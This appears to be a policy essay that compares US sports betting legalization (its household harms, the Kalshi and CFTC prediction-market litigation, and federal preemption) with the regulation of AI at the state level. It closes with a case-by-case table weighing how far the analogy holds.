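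Most people in these records never bet, so the harm to those who do must be larger than the average. Goss and Mangrum estimate that legalization brought 3.1 percent of the population into betting in a given quarter. If those people accounted for the whole rise in delinquency, their delinquency rate rose by about 10 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on how many people count as bettors. Surveys they cite found that 10 to 15 percent of adults had bet online in the past year, and if the same harm were spread over that group, its rate would have risen by only two or three points.

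Betting can also reduce savings without leading to missed payments. In *Gambling Away Stability*, Baker, Balthrop and colleagues studied household transactions and found that betting significantly reduced savings and did not replace other gambling or spending. Slides that Baker and colleagues prepared for Minnesota's Senate in January 2025, based on 230,000 households, estimated that net investment fell by about $1 for every $1 bet. An earlier version had implied about $2, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Households with little money to spare also ran up credit card balances and overdrew their accounts more often. A comfortable household may accept a smaller investment account in exchange for entertainment, but the same bets can leave a household already short of money with expensive debt.

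Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, studied whether households had enough to eat in nine states that legalized betting between 2021 and 2023. Food sufficiency fell by 2.1 percent among working-age adults without a college degree. The effect lasted for three to five months during football seasons. This timing strengthens the case that betting caused the drop, since a general economic decline would be unlikely to follow the football calendar.

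### Searches, diagnoses and suicides

The first widely reported health study, published by Yeola and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, measured how often people searched online for help. According to CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds*, they analyzed searches from January 2016 to June 2024 for phrases such as "gambling addiction hotline" and found 23 percent more nationwide after the *Murphy* ruling than expected without it. A passage from the study reproduced by Stop Predatory Gambling, an advocacy group, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 30 percent. The increases after sportsbooks opened included 67 percent in Ohio and 37 percent in New York.

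Searches are an uncertain measure of addiction, because a worried relative or a person who has just seen a helpline number in an advertisement may search for the same words as someone who is addicted. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024) used spending records in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*. They followed 717,724 gamblers over five years and compared each state that legalized with a weighted mix of states that had not. Legalization increased both helpline calls and gambling that was excessive relative to income. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling*, traced more of the lasting increase to people who had gambled before legalization than to new gamblers, although the earlier gamblers made up only 17.3 percent of the sample.

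Medical diagnoses fit less well with the theory that legalization increased harm. *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60%* (Bartelt, Cox and colleagues, 2026) examined records for more than 197 million adults. Between early 2018 and early 2026, quarterly diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.8 per 100,000 patients in states that legalized betting and fell from 3.1 to 2.2 in the others. But the increase occurred at about the same time across the legal states, regardless of when each had legalized. If legalization were the main cause, diagnoses should have risen first in the states that legalized first.

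Bartelt and colleagues suggest that prediction markets may have contributed. But people can use those markets in every state, and diagnoses fell where betting stayed illegal. Doctors in the legal states may have become more alert to gambling problems, but the records cannot show whether they did.

The evidence on mental health is newer. Johns Hopkins researchers studied eight years of insurance records in a 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They linked online legalization to modest increases in prescriptions for depression and anxiety and in outpatient visits (Dolan, 2026, *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment?*). The increases were as large as 7.2 percent (Tupikova, 2026, *Johns Hopkins Study Ties Legal Online Sports Betting to Up to 7.2%*). The records cover only people insured through an employer, so they miss many who have lost their jobs. Treatment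 can also increase because more people seek help, even if no more are ill.

Studies of suicide have reached conflicting results, and the evidence is too weak to support a confident claim. *Let it Ride!*, a difference-in-differences study, links online betting to an increase in suicide, while Taylor and colleagues found no conclusive effect. A conference paper, *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* (2026), reports no detectable change overall but an increase of about 2 per 100,000 among males aged 15 to 34 and a decrease of about 2.4 per 100,000 among those aged 35 to 54. Young men bet the most, so an increase among them is plausible. A decrease among middle-aged men is much harder to explain, and the two opposite results may partly reflect chance.

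*Gambling and Substance Use* used a large federal health survey and found that young men who binge drank did so about 10 percent more often after states legalized online sports betting, but smoking did not measurably change.

### What online access adds

The 2024 draft by Hollenbeck and colleagues found that legal betting overall had no detectable effect on bankruptcies or debts in collection, but that online betting increased both. *Let it Ride!* found no link between calls to a national gambling hotline and the opening of physical sportsbooks, but a strong link with online legalization. Studies that count a state as exposed from the opening of its first physical sportsbook can therefore miss much of the harm. New York's first physical sportsbooks opened in July 2019, but the state did not allow online betting until January 2022.

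About 91 percent of the money in the draft's betting data came through online channels, so online launches may do more harm because people bet much more. The results do not prove that a bet on a phone does more damage than the same bet at a counter. This distinction may not matter much to a legislature deciding whether to allow online betting. It matters more to a state that already has it and is considering deposit limits or slower withdrawals from a bank account, because those rules would change how people bet as well as how much.

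### Borders, the pandemic and illegal bookmakers

A bettor in a state without legal betting can drive across the border, open an account and place a bet. Goss and Mangrum found that betting spending also rose in counties within 15 miles of a legal state, by about 14 percent of the increase in legal states. The effect almost disappeared by 60 miles. Before Missouri launched its own market, residents of Kansas City and St. Louis could bet a short drive away. Neighboring states collected the tax on those bets, while some of the unpaid debts stayed in Missouri.

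Accounting for cross-border betting hardly changed Goss and Mangrum's main result. They estimated that delinquency rose 0.30 points when they ignored borders and 0.31 points when they accounted for them. Ignoring borders should understate the harm somewhat, because residents of comparison states who bet across the border make those states look worse.

Their border results raise more doubt about whether betting caused the missed payments. Among people under 40, credit card delinquency rose by 1.25 points in the nearby counties and 1.02 points in legal states, yet only about 1 percent of households in those counties put money into a sportsbook in a given quarter. Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states spend some of their betting tax on help for gamblers, which the nearby counties lack. This could explain some of the gap, but betting alone could hardly have caused so many missed payments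 unless young adults there bet far more than their neighbors. The estimate is imprecise, and something else may have pushed up debt in the same places.

The pandemic may also have affected the results, because many states launched online betting while government payments were first raising household savings and then running out. Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, argues that this distorted the findings of the 2024 papers. *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative* (Edelstein, 2025) reports his finding that bankruptcies fell by 40 percent between 2019 and 2024 in states that legalized mobile betting early, compared with 34 percent nationally.

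Mandel's comparison is raw and cannot show what would have happened without betting, but it does give reason to doubt the largest bankruptcy estimates. If betting had raised bankruptcies by 25 percent in those early states, bankruptcies there would have fallen by 52 percent without it, far more than in the country as a whole. The comparison gives much less reason to doubt the smaller effects on late payments, which would be hard to see in state totals.

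A national shock like the pandemic biases a difference-in-differences estimate only if it affected states that legalized differently from states that didn't. Hollenbeck and colleagues compared 13 state policies on social assistance and pandemic relief and found a significant difference in only one, the duration of unemployment benefits, which lasted longer in the states that legalized. Goss and Mangrum's main estimate excludes the spring quarter of 2020, when most sports stopped, and the states that had legalized before 2020. The effect on delinquency they found is therefore harder to attribute to the pandemic.

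None of these studies measures illegal betting well. Card records show deposits at licensed sportsbooks but not cash paid to a bookmaker, so some of the tenfold rise in spending may come from people who were already betting illegally. Credit reports are more useful here because they show an unpaid car loan whether the borrower bet legally or illegally. Delinquencies rose, which should not have happened if legalization had only moved existing bets to licensed companies.

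### Six years from the ruling to the evidence

In May 2018 the Supreme Court let states legalize sports betting, and online betting began in New Jersey that August. The first two major papers on betting and household finances, by Hollenbeck's and Baker's teams, appeared in July 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*. Good evidence therefore came about six years after the law changed, and by then 38 states had legalized betting.

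Some of this delay was unavoidable. Few states had online betting before 2020, and bankruptcies did not rise until two years after a launch. The health evidence took longer, about seven years for the study of searches and more than eight for the study of insurance records.

Political responses to the evidence have been limited. The SAFE Bet Act reached Congress two months after the 2024 papers, but never got out of committee. In January 2025 the Minnesota Senate's finance committee received the findings of both teams, including Hollenbeck (2025), in *Sports Gambling research overview*. No state legalized betting that year, but few were left to do so, and most of those faced other obstacles. In March 2026, four years after online betting began in New York, the New York City Public Advocate's *Play it Safe* (2026) addressed how to reduce gambling harm in the state. Illinois had meanwhile raised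 its taxes, but mainly because it needed money. More than eight years after *Murphy*, the country still had no national safeguards based on this research.

The patchwork of state laws was a fairly good experiment on whether online betting causes financial trouble, but it was less useful for learning which rules reduce that trouble. It is hard to isolate the effect of one rule because states differ in taxes, advertising rules and help for gamblers all at once, and the same two companies dominate most markets. Most states also decided whether to legalize betting without waiting for results from the early ones. The experiment is becoming harder to repeat because prediction markets now offer sports contracts in the states that never legalized betting, as the Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet* notes.

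### Could researchers study state AI laws the same way?

Comparing states works well for studying betting because an app checks which state a customer is in before taking a bet. Even with some cross-border betting, researchers can find unaffected people 60 miles away. An AI company that changes its product for one state may change it for everyone, which would leave no unaffected state for comparison.

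Oregon's requirement that companion chatbots remind young users to take a break shows the problem. If a company added the reminder nationwide and very long conversations fell by 10 percent in both Oregon and Idaho, a difference-in-differences study would find no effect, even though the law had worked in both states. A better study would compare companies that changed their chatbots with companies that did not, or find a company that shows the reminder only where the law requires it. Either study would need usage records that companies have little reason to share. Hospital and insurance records are easier to obtain but rarely show whether a patient had been using a chatbot.

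Hiring rules may be easier to evaluate. Researchers could send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's apparent race, and see whether the gap in callbacks narrows in Colorado after its new law takes effect in January 2027. Because national employers might use the same software everywhere, the cleanest comparison would be between local employers in Colorado and those in neighboring states. Researchers would not have a full year of data until 2028.

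California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, which makes their effects harder to study. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026), a paper on evaluating state laws, explains that if every state starts at once, researchers cannot easily tell whether an effect changes because the law has been in place longer or because conditions have changed. Conditions change quickly with AI, so a rule that works on the hiring software of 2027 may do little about the software of 2029.

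Deepfake laws give researchers more states and more varied dates to compare, but their effect is hard to measure. Victims may report more fakes to the police once a law makes them a crime, so a successful law could appear to have made the problem worse. The person who makes a fake may also live in a different state from the victim. Surveys that ask people whether someone has made a fake image of them would avoid the reporting problem if they began before the law took effect.

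For the catastrophic risks covered by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, researchers have almost no events to count. If a law cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years would rise from 82 percent to 90 percent. Even a law that halved the risk would therefore probably leave the same record as no law. Researchers could instead study whether developers run more safety tests or fix more of the problems that auditors find, but those measure effort, and their link to the risk would remain uncertain.

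Betting researchers could use credit records that lenders had kept for years for their own purposes. AI researchers will often lack such a baseline. Colorado's duty to keep records of automated decisions, for example, begins only when the rest of its new law takes effect in January 2027. Unless the state or a research group collects data from employers before then, researchers may have no reliable earlier data to compare with what they collect under the law.

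## Kalshi and the federal challenge to state betting law

Kalshi is an online exchange where people can stake money on football games, elections and many other events. It has no state betting licence and pays no state betting tax, but it set out to serve customers across the country, including in California and Texas, where sports betting is still illegal. The company argues that it sells financial contracts, which only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives exchanges, may regulate. If the Supreme Court agrees, states will lose control of a product that competes directly with their licensed sportsbooks, without Congress passing a new law.

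### A 60-cent contract

Kalshi offers event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the Kansas City Chiefs win on Sunday costs 60 cents. Traders commonly read that price as a 60 percent chance of a win, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. A customer who buys 100 contracts pays $60. She receives $100 if the Chiefs win, a profit of $40, and nothing if they lose. Someone else has paid $40 for the opposite contracts and collects the $100 if the Chiefs lose.

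A customer at a sportsbook can also risk $60 to win $40. But the sportsbook sets the odds, takes the other side of the bet and builds in a margin. It might in effect charge $62 for a $100 payout on the Chiefs and $42 for the same payout on their opponents. If it sells one of each, it collects $104, pays out $100 and keeps $4 whoever wins. An exchange instead matches customers with each other at prices they accept and charges trading fees.

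The customer can also sell her contracts during the game. If the Chiefs lead at halftime and the price reaches 80 cents, she can sell for $80 and make a $20 profit. Many sportsbooks also let customers cash out early, but the sportsbook sets the price. The difference between an exchange and a bookmaker is also less clear in practice than in theory because, as Vladeck (2026) points out in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Kalshi sometimes takes part in trades on its own exchange.

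An exchange that offers event contracts to the public registers with the CFTC as a "designated contract market." Until 2000, an exchange also needed the agency's approval for each new futures contract and had to show that trading it would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress dropped both requirements that year, and an exchange can now certify for itself that a contract complies with the law and start trading without a review. A sportsbook in New Jersey, by contrast, needs a local partner, a licence and the state's approval before it opens.

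Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Sports reportedly account for more than 85 percent of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service. LexBlog puts the volume on all prediction markets at over $25 billion in March 2026.

### How sports contracts reached the market

The CFTC used to oppose contracts on sports games. A "special rule" in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the agency block event contracts it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. In 2011 the agency adopted Rule 40.11, which on its face banned every contract in those categories but did not define "gaming." In 2020, when an exchange tried to list contracts on NFL games, CFTC staff proposed an order against them, and the exchange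 withdrew them before the commissioners voted.

The policy began to weaken in a dispute over elections. The CFTC barred Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress, reasoning that anyone who traded them was gambling. Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the agency had to consider the underlying event rather than the act of trading. The judge concluded that the contracts did not involve gaming because an election is not a game. An appeals court let trading begin that October, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

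That ruling did not obviously help sports contracts, because sports are games. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange that had certified and listed them to suspend trading. The exchange refused, and the agency never acted to stop it. After a change of leadership, the agency began defending sports contracts in court.

### The legal argument and the states' replies

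The case for federal control starts with the legal definition of a "swap." Most swaps are agreements between banks or large companies, for instance to exchange a variable interest rate for a fixed one. But Dodd-Frank defines the term broadly enough to include a contract whose payment depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Kalshi and the CFTC conclude that a contract on a Chiefs game is a swap because a Chiefs victory can affect hotels, restaurants and shirt sales.

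The states reply that this reading covers far too much. If an effect on local hotels is enough to make a contract a swap, an ordinary bet at a sportsbook is also a swap. Members of the public may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, so every sportsbook in Nevada would have been breaking federal law since the definition took effect. Congress seems unlikely to have outlawed Nevada's sportsbooks without anyone mentioning it. When the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Ryan Nelson struggled to see why the law should treat contracts on sports differently from contracts on casino games, InGame reported.

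Federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on registered exchanges. Kalshi reads "exclusive" to mean that no state, including New Jersey, may demand a licence or forbid a trade. A practical argument also supports this reading. An exchange pools buyers and sellers from the whole country and could hardly apply a separate rulebook to each pair of traders.

The states read the phrase more narrowly, as giving the CFTC sole control of derivatives markets without removing their older power over gambling. The statute's timing supports their reading. When Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, PASPA still stopped most states from legalizing sports betting. If Kalshi is right, Congress kept that ban while allowing sports betting on exchanges nationwide. Courts that presume Congress does not lightly displace traditional state powers will want clearer evidence than a general definition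 of swaps.

Both sides also rely on the special rule. Kalshi argues that the CFTC's power to block gaming contracts implies that such contracts are swaps under the agency's control, and that Congress wrote that the agency "may" block them, not that it must. The states point to a 2010 Senate discussion between Dianne Feinstein and Blanche Lincoln, who has since become a lobbyist for Kalshi. The Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament came up in that discussion, and the states say it shows that Congress always meant to keep sports contracts off exchanges.

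The CFTC has not helped its case by changing its account of what gaming means. According to InGame, its lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that sports contracts did not involve gaming, a term he applied to casino-style games. In June 2026 the agency proposed a definition that plainly includes sports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) predicted that both sides would use the proposal in court. The CFTC can present it as proof that federal regulators are actively supervising these contracts. The states can answer that admitting the contracts involve gaming does not show that Congress took away state authority over gambling.

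The dispute is over what Congress meant when it defined "swap" in 2010. The wording of the definition favors Kalshi, but the history and the consequences of reading it literally favor the states. The constitutional test from *Murphy* should not be an obstacle for Kalshi, because the federal statute regulates exchanges and traders directly.

### Three appeals courts and a criminal case

According to Vladeck, the Third, Ninth and Sixth Circuits had split two to one on that dispute by November 2026. Kalshi won against New Jersey in the Third Circuit. An appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts in its own group of states. Kalshi wanted a single national rule, but for now the same contract can be exempt from state gambling law in one part of the country and subject to it in another.

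New Jersey, which had won *Murphy* eight years earlier, asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to settle the matter. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) describes a dispute between dozens of states and an industry that the Trump administration strongly supports. By mid-October, other states and the NFL were among those urging the Court to take up sports contracts, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026). Three petitions from two of the appeals court cases were pending in November. Vladeck thought the Court would have to step in, perhaps as early as its current term.

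The CFTC has brought some of these cases itself. By June 2026 it had sued gambling authorities in eight states and had filed briefs supporting the exchanges in Massachusetts and Nevada, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*. In late October it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

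Utah permits no gambling, not even a lottery, so Kalshi could not have satisfied the state by buying a licence and paying tax. New Jersey fought PASPA because that federal law stopped it from allowing betting, whereas a federal agency is trying to stop Utah from forbidding it.

### The rules of October and December

On October 9, 2026, the CFTC issued an interim final rule declaring that sportsbook wagers and casino games are not swaps. The agency was trying to answer the objection that its theory would turn sportsbooks into illegal swap dealers. The rule takes effect on publication, before the agency considers public comments. A companion proposal would confirm that event contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather are swaps. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as affirming that states have no authority over these markets.

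VitalLaw's *CFTC* summarizes the agency's reasons for the distinction. A sportsbook's customer bets against the house at a price the house sets, and normally cannot trade the bet. An exchange's customers deal with each other at market prices, and a third party called a clearinghouse guarantees payment. States and tribes have historically regulated casino-style gambling under special laws, and the CFTC knows of nobody in the derivatives industry who considers such gambling a swap.

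The tests in the rule depend less on these features than on who supervises the company. Under the "Provider Test," the CFTC asks whether a state or tribal gaming authority supervises the business and regulates the product as gaming. Suppose a New Yorker stakes $60 on the Chiefs through FanDuel and the same amount through Kalshi. Her possible gain and loss are the same, but the first transaction counts as gambling under the test because New York supervises FanDuel's sportsbook. New York does not supervise Kalshi because Kalshi says the state has no right to. The test therefore comes close to assuming that states have no such right, which is the question before the courts.

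On December 4 the CFTC approved a final rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations," on which event contracts it may block (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). A 2024 proposal would have banned whole categories of contracts, but the agency's new leadership withdrew it in February. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that instead, the agency will first decide whether an activity on Congress's list, such as war or gaming, determines how a contract pays out. If so, it will decide whether that particular contract is contrary to the public interest.

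The June version of the rule shows how the agency meant to apply the second question to sports. It defined gaming as a rule-governed activity that people pursue for recreation or to entertain others, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers football but not elections. A contract on the result of a game would still usually pass because its price might provide useful information. It would also count in the contract's favor if the league had its own integrity unit or if there were an agreement to share information with the league.

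The June proposal was much stricter on contracts that one person could easily manipulate. The CFTC said it would probably reject those on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, games below college level or a single action such as one pitch. Its position on single pitches was stricter than that of the licensed operators, which merely capped those bets, and only after the Clase indictment. States would lose control of which sports customers can bet on, and at what age, to an agency with far less experience of gambling.

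On November 23 the CFTC also approved a separate method of reporting trading data for certain event contracts whose buyers pay the full possible loss in advance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026). On December 3 it proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and the use of credit cards to fund accounts. States already regulate several of these matters, so the proposal would replace some of the protections their residents would lose if state law no longer applied, but it would not replace the state tax.

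The December 4 rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so no earlier than February 2027. It will resolve an apparent conflict in the position of the CFTC, which has been defending sports contracts in court while its own Rule 40.11 appeared to ban them. The rule cannot settle who has authority over those contracts, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reading. The justices may still find the CFTC's distinction between a swap and a bet persuasive.

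### What the states and operators stand to lose

According to Gayed, the CFTC reported in the December rule that sports contracts reached about $6 billion in volume in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. Contracts that combine several outcomes, much like a sportsbook's parlays, added $545 million. Licensed sportsbooks took about $13.9 billion in bets in an average month that year.

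These totals are not directly comparable. If a trader buys a contract and later sells it, both trades count toward the volume, and some exchanges count a 60-cent contract as a full dollar. Some traders are professional firms, and others live in states without a legal sportsbook. State and local betting taxes came to about 2.2 percent of the amount bet in 2025. If every dollar of the $6 billion had otherwise gone to licensed operators, the lost tax would have been about $133 million for the month, but the true loss was probably much smaller.

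So far, legal betting has slowed somewhat, but tax revenue has not collapsed. Betting at licensed sportsbooks fell slightly in early 2026. Prediction markets were growing quickly at the time, but Illinois had also made small bets more expensive, and operators had no large new states to enter. Tax receipts rose that fiscal year in Illinois and Maryland, though both had raised their rates. New York, whose rate did not change, was still collecting nearly $100 million a month in mid-2026.

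Researchers will find it hard to separate these causes because prediction markets opened to most of the country at once. Court orders that temporarily shut Kalshi out of individual states could give them a comparison.

The largest operators have fought the exchanges but have also begun to compete with them. In December 2025 DraftKings and FanDuel launched prediction-market apps, offering sports contracts mainly in states where they could not take bets. The apps let them enter states such as California, despite the defeat of Proposition 27. The operators have to be careful, however, because state regulators who consider the contracts illegal gambling can threaten their betting licences.

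A sportsbook operator might not want to move its existing customers to an exchange even if that became legal everywhere. On a $100 bet in New York, a 9.5 percent hold gives the operator $9.50, of which it keeps about $4.65 after the 51 percent tax. Before other costs, an exchange would have to earn more than $4.65 in fees on the same $100 to be worth more to the operator. The greater danger is that customers leave for better prices elsewhere, because a sportsbook that pays New York's tax cannot easily match the prices of an exchange that pays none.

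Shareholders' reactions are not much of a guide, since the evidence is only one morning's trading. On December 4, DraftKings shares rose 1.3 percent by midday while the broad market fell by about as much, and Robinhood, a brokerage that offers event contracts, fell 4 percent. Gayed attributes the gap to investors weighing federal approval against the proposed advertising limits and the state lawsuits.

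Even a partial victory for Kalshi would weaken the states' bargaining position. Illinois was able to raise its taxes twice because FanDuel had no other lawful way to serve bettors in Chicago. A federal exchange would give the company one, and legislators would have to consider how many customers the next tax increase would drive to it. Illinois's new tax on prediction markets could let the state tax the exchanges too, but that tax may depend on the outcome of the same litigation.

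### An old statute in place of a new one

Defenders of state AI laws usually watch Congress for signs of preemption, but the Kalshi dispute shows that an existing federal statute can also displace a patchwork of state laws. Congress defined "swap" after a banking crisis, eight years before any state outside the four exempted by PASPA could license a sportsbook. Kalshi later found that the definition might cover its product, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted that reading and began suing states that disagreed.

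After *Murphy*, congressional inaction left the states in charge of betting, and operators had to win a vote in each legislature. If the CFTC's reading prevails, inaction will instead protect exchanges such as Kalshi, which never had to ask Congress for help. States such as New Jersey will then need Congress to pass a law that lets them regulate the exchanges.

A later administration could weaken this arrangement without Congress. The CFTC moved from blocking event contracts to promoting them within about a year, and a new chairman could start blocking sports contracts under the special rule. A Supreme Court ruling that the states have no power over these contracts would be harder to undo, and it would leave residents of every state dependent on how one small federal agency used its discretion.

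### The executive branch and state AI laws

The Trump administration has looked for a similar way around state AI laws. The president's December 11, 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, gave instructions to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None of these agencies has a statute comparable to the one the CFTC relies on.

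The order had the Justice Department form a group of lawyers, the AI Litigation Task Force, to sue states over their AI laws. It suggested arguing that these laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upheld a California law on how farmers treat pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A conflict with federal rules is also hard to show when so few exist. When the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, it relied on equal protection instead. It was asking the court to find one law unconstitutional, which is a much narrower claim than saying that only the federal government may regulate a whole field.

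The FCC had to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers that would override conflicting state rules. The commission regulates communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not clearly either. It has also lost a similar argument over state law. In 2017 it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over others, and told the states not to adopt their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket order to the states, because an agency that disclaims authority over a subject cannot also preempt state law on it. California was later able to enforce its own net neutrality law.

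The FTC had to explain when its power over deceptive business practices displaces state laws that require an AI model to change truthful answers. If a state required a chatbot to state something false, a company might have to break either state or federal law. But states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's for decades, and Congress never gave the agency exclusive control of the subject. Most state AI laws also do not require false answers. A rule that a chatbot must tell users it is not human, for example, seems to prevent deception.

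The Commerce Department was to list the state AI laws it considered onerous and limit access to some broadband grants for the states that passed them. Listing a law does not invalidate it. The grant restrictions are a more serious threat, although states can refuse the grants and the department can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized.

The CFTC's effort differs from all these others because it relies on the phrase "exclusive jurisdiction." The CFTC can point to a defined product, a place to trade it and statutory language that may exclude all other regulators. Kalshi is also federally registered, so it can tell state regulators that it already answers to the federal government. No AI developer can register with a federal agency in exchange for freedom from state law. The appeals courts have split over the CFTC's position even with these advantages, which suggests that a case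 without them would be much weaker.

An older federal statute might still displace state laws on AI software that qualifies as a medical device. The statute bars states from adding certain requirements for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court applied that bar to lawsuits over a device that federal regulators had approved after a detailed review. It would not protect developers of general chatbots or hiring tools.

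The executive order can also affect states even if the government doesn't win in court. A legislature may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant, and a company that expects a state law to be struck down may delay complying with it. In betting, the CFTC's support has already let exchanges build a national customer base while judges decide whether that was legal. AI developers likewise gain time if the threat of a lawsuit delays a state law, even when the government's legal argument is weak.

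### Federal access to models before release

The executive branch has influenced the release of new models more directly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

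The Commerce Department, like the CFTC, used an existing power for a new purpose. But it restricted the companies and left state law alone, whereas the CFTC is trying to free exchanges from state regulators. A developer that gives federal officials early access must still register under New York's RAISE Act and send its incident reports to California. Neither a 30-day federal examination nor a decision to let a release go ahead exempts the developer from those duties.

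The framework could eventually lead to a claim more like Kalshi's. If federal officials examined a model and allowed its release, the developer might argue that a state could not punish it for the same risk. Courts have accepted similar arguments where Congress set up a formal approval process, as it did for some medical devices. A voluntary arrangement under an executive order is a much weaker basis for that argument, and the next president could end it with another order. Developers who want federal examination to replace state supervision still need a statute that explicitly provides for it.

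## Where the comparison holds, where it fails, and what it forecasts

The history of sports betting legalization is a fairly good guide to how Congress, state legislators and large companies will act on AI. It is a poor guide to whether AI rules will work, because each legal bet takes place in one known state, while a single AI model can serve the whole country.

### The eight cases side by side

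| Case | Betting outcome | AI counterpart | Is the same cause at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Murphy* ruling | The Supreme Court ended the federal ban, Congress did not replace it, and most states legalized betting | The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and states kept passing them | Partly. Congress could not agree on a national rule in either field, but states never needed a court's permission to regulate AI |
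| Licensing | States set very different prices for entry but shared a technical standard | New York requires registration, and three states have similar frontier laws | Partly. Copying saves legislators work, but a state has little power to keep a model out |
| Data-sharing | Nearly all operators used official league data anyway, and Tennessee repealed its mandate | Developers must publish safety frameworks and file reports | No. Official data helped operators sell bets, while developers gain little from revealing dangers |
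| Integrity monitoring | Alerts from sportsbooks helped expose two schemes | Developers report critical safety incidents to states | No. Sportsbooks report people who cheat them, while developers report their own failures |
| Lobbying | Operators won good terms from legislators but lost badly with California's voters | The RAISE Act lost its toughest provisions in negotiation, while AI money had mixed results in elections | Yes. Companies influence the details of a bill more easily than they influence voters |
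| Changing the rules | Illinois raised its betting taxes twice | Colorado narrowed its AI Act before it took effect | No. Illinois needed revenue, while Colorado's law raised none and burdened much of its economy |
| Studies of harm | Good evidence came about six years after the ruling | Researchers have few results on state AI laws | Partly. Legislators acted before the evidence in both fields, but nationwide products make states harder to compare |
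| Prediction markets | A federal agency says an old statute overrides state betting law, and appeals courts disagree | An executive order tells agencies to look for ways around state AI laws | Partly. The administration wants a similar result, but no AI statute gives an agency exclusive control |

Lobbying is the only clear match. The partial matches mostly come from features of American government, such as deadlock in Congress and state legislators' readiness to copy laws other states have passed. Those should apply to AI too. Tax revenue and the sportsbooks' wish to catch cheats are specific to betting, and a forecast about AI laws that depends on either will probably be wrong.

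### Forty states, one ruling

The forty states with legal betting are closer to one trial than to forty. All of them were responding to the same ruling, most dealt with the same two leading operators, and legislators could see their own residents placing bets in neighboring states, which collected the tax.

Under a standard formula, *n* cases with an average pairwise correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. Forty states with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore count as about two independent cases (40 / 20.5). Nobody has measured the real correlation, which must vary with the question. It is probably lower for tax rates, which differ widely between states, than for the decision to legalize.

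On what Congress does after a field opens to the states, betting supplies exactly one case.

### Which differences matter most

The biggest difference is how far a state's rule reaches. New York's 51 percent tax has little effect on a bettor in Ohio, but an Illinois audit covers a developer whose model Ohioans also use. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois. The laws encourage this because, according to DLA Piper (2026), neither California nor Illinois sets a minimum amount of in-state activity before its frontier law applies.

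Three large states can therefore come close to making a national rule, which no group of betting states could do. This also gives a fourth state less reason to pass its own law. Every state that legalized betting gained its own tax revenue, whereas Vermont would gain little from requiring a safety framework that California already makes developers publish. People in other states have a stronger complaint than they would about betting laws, because they live with AI rules made by legislators they cannot vote out.

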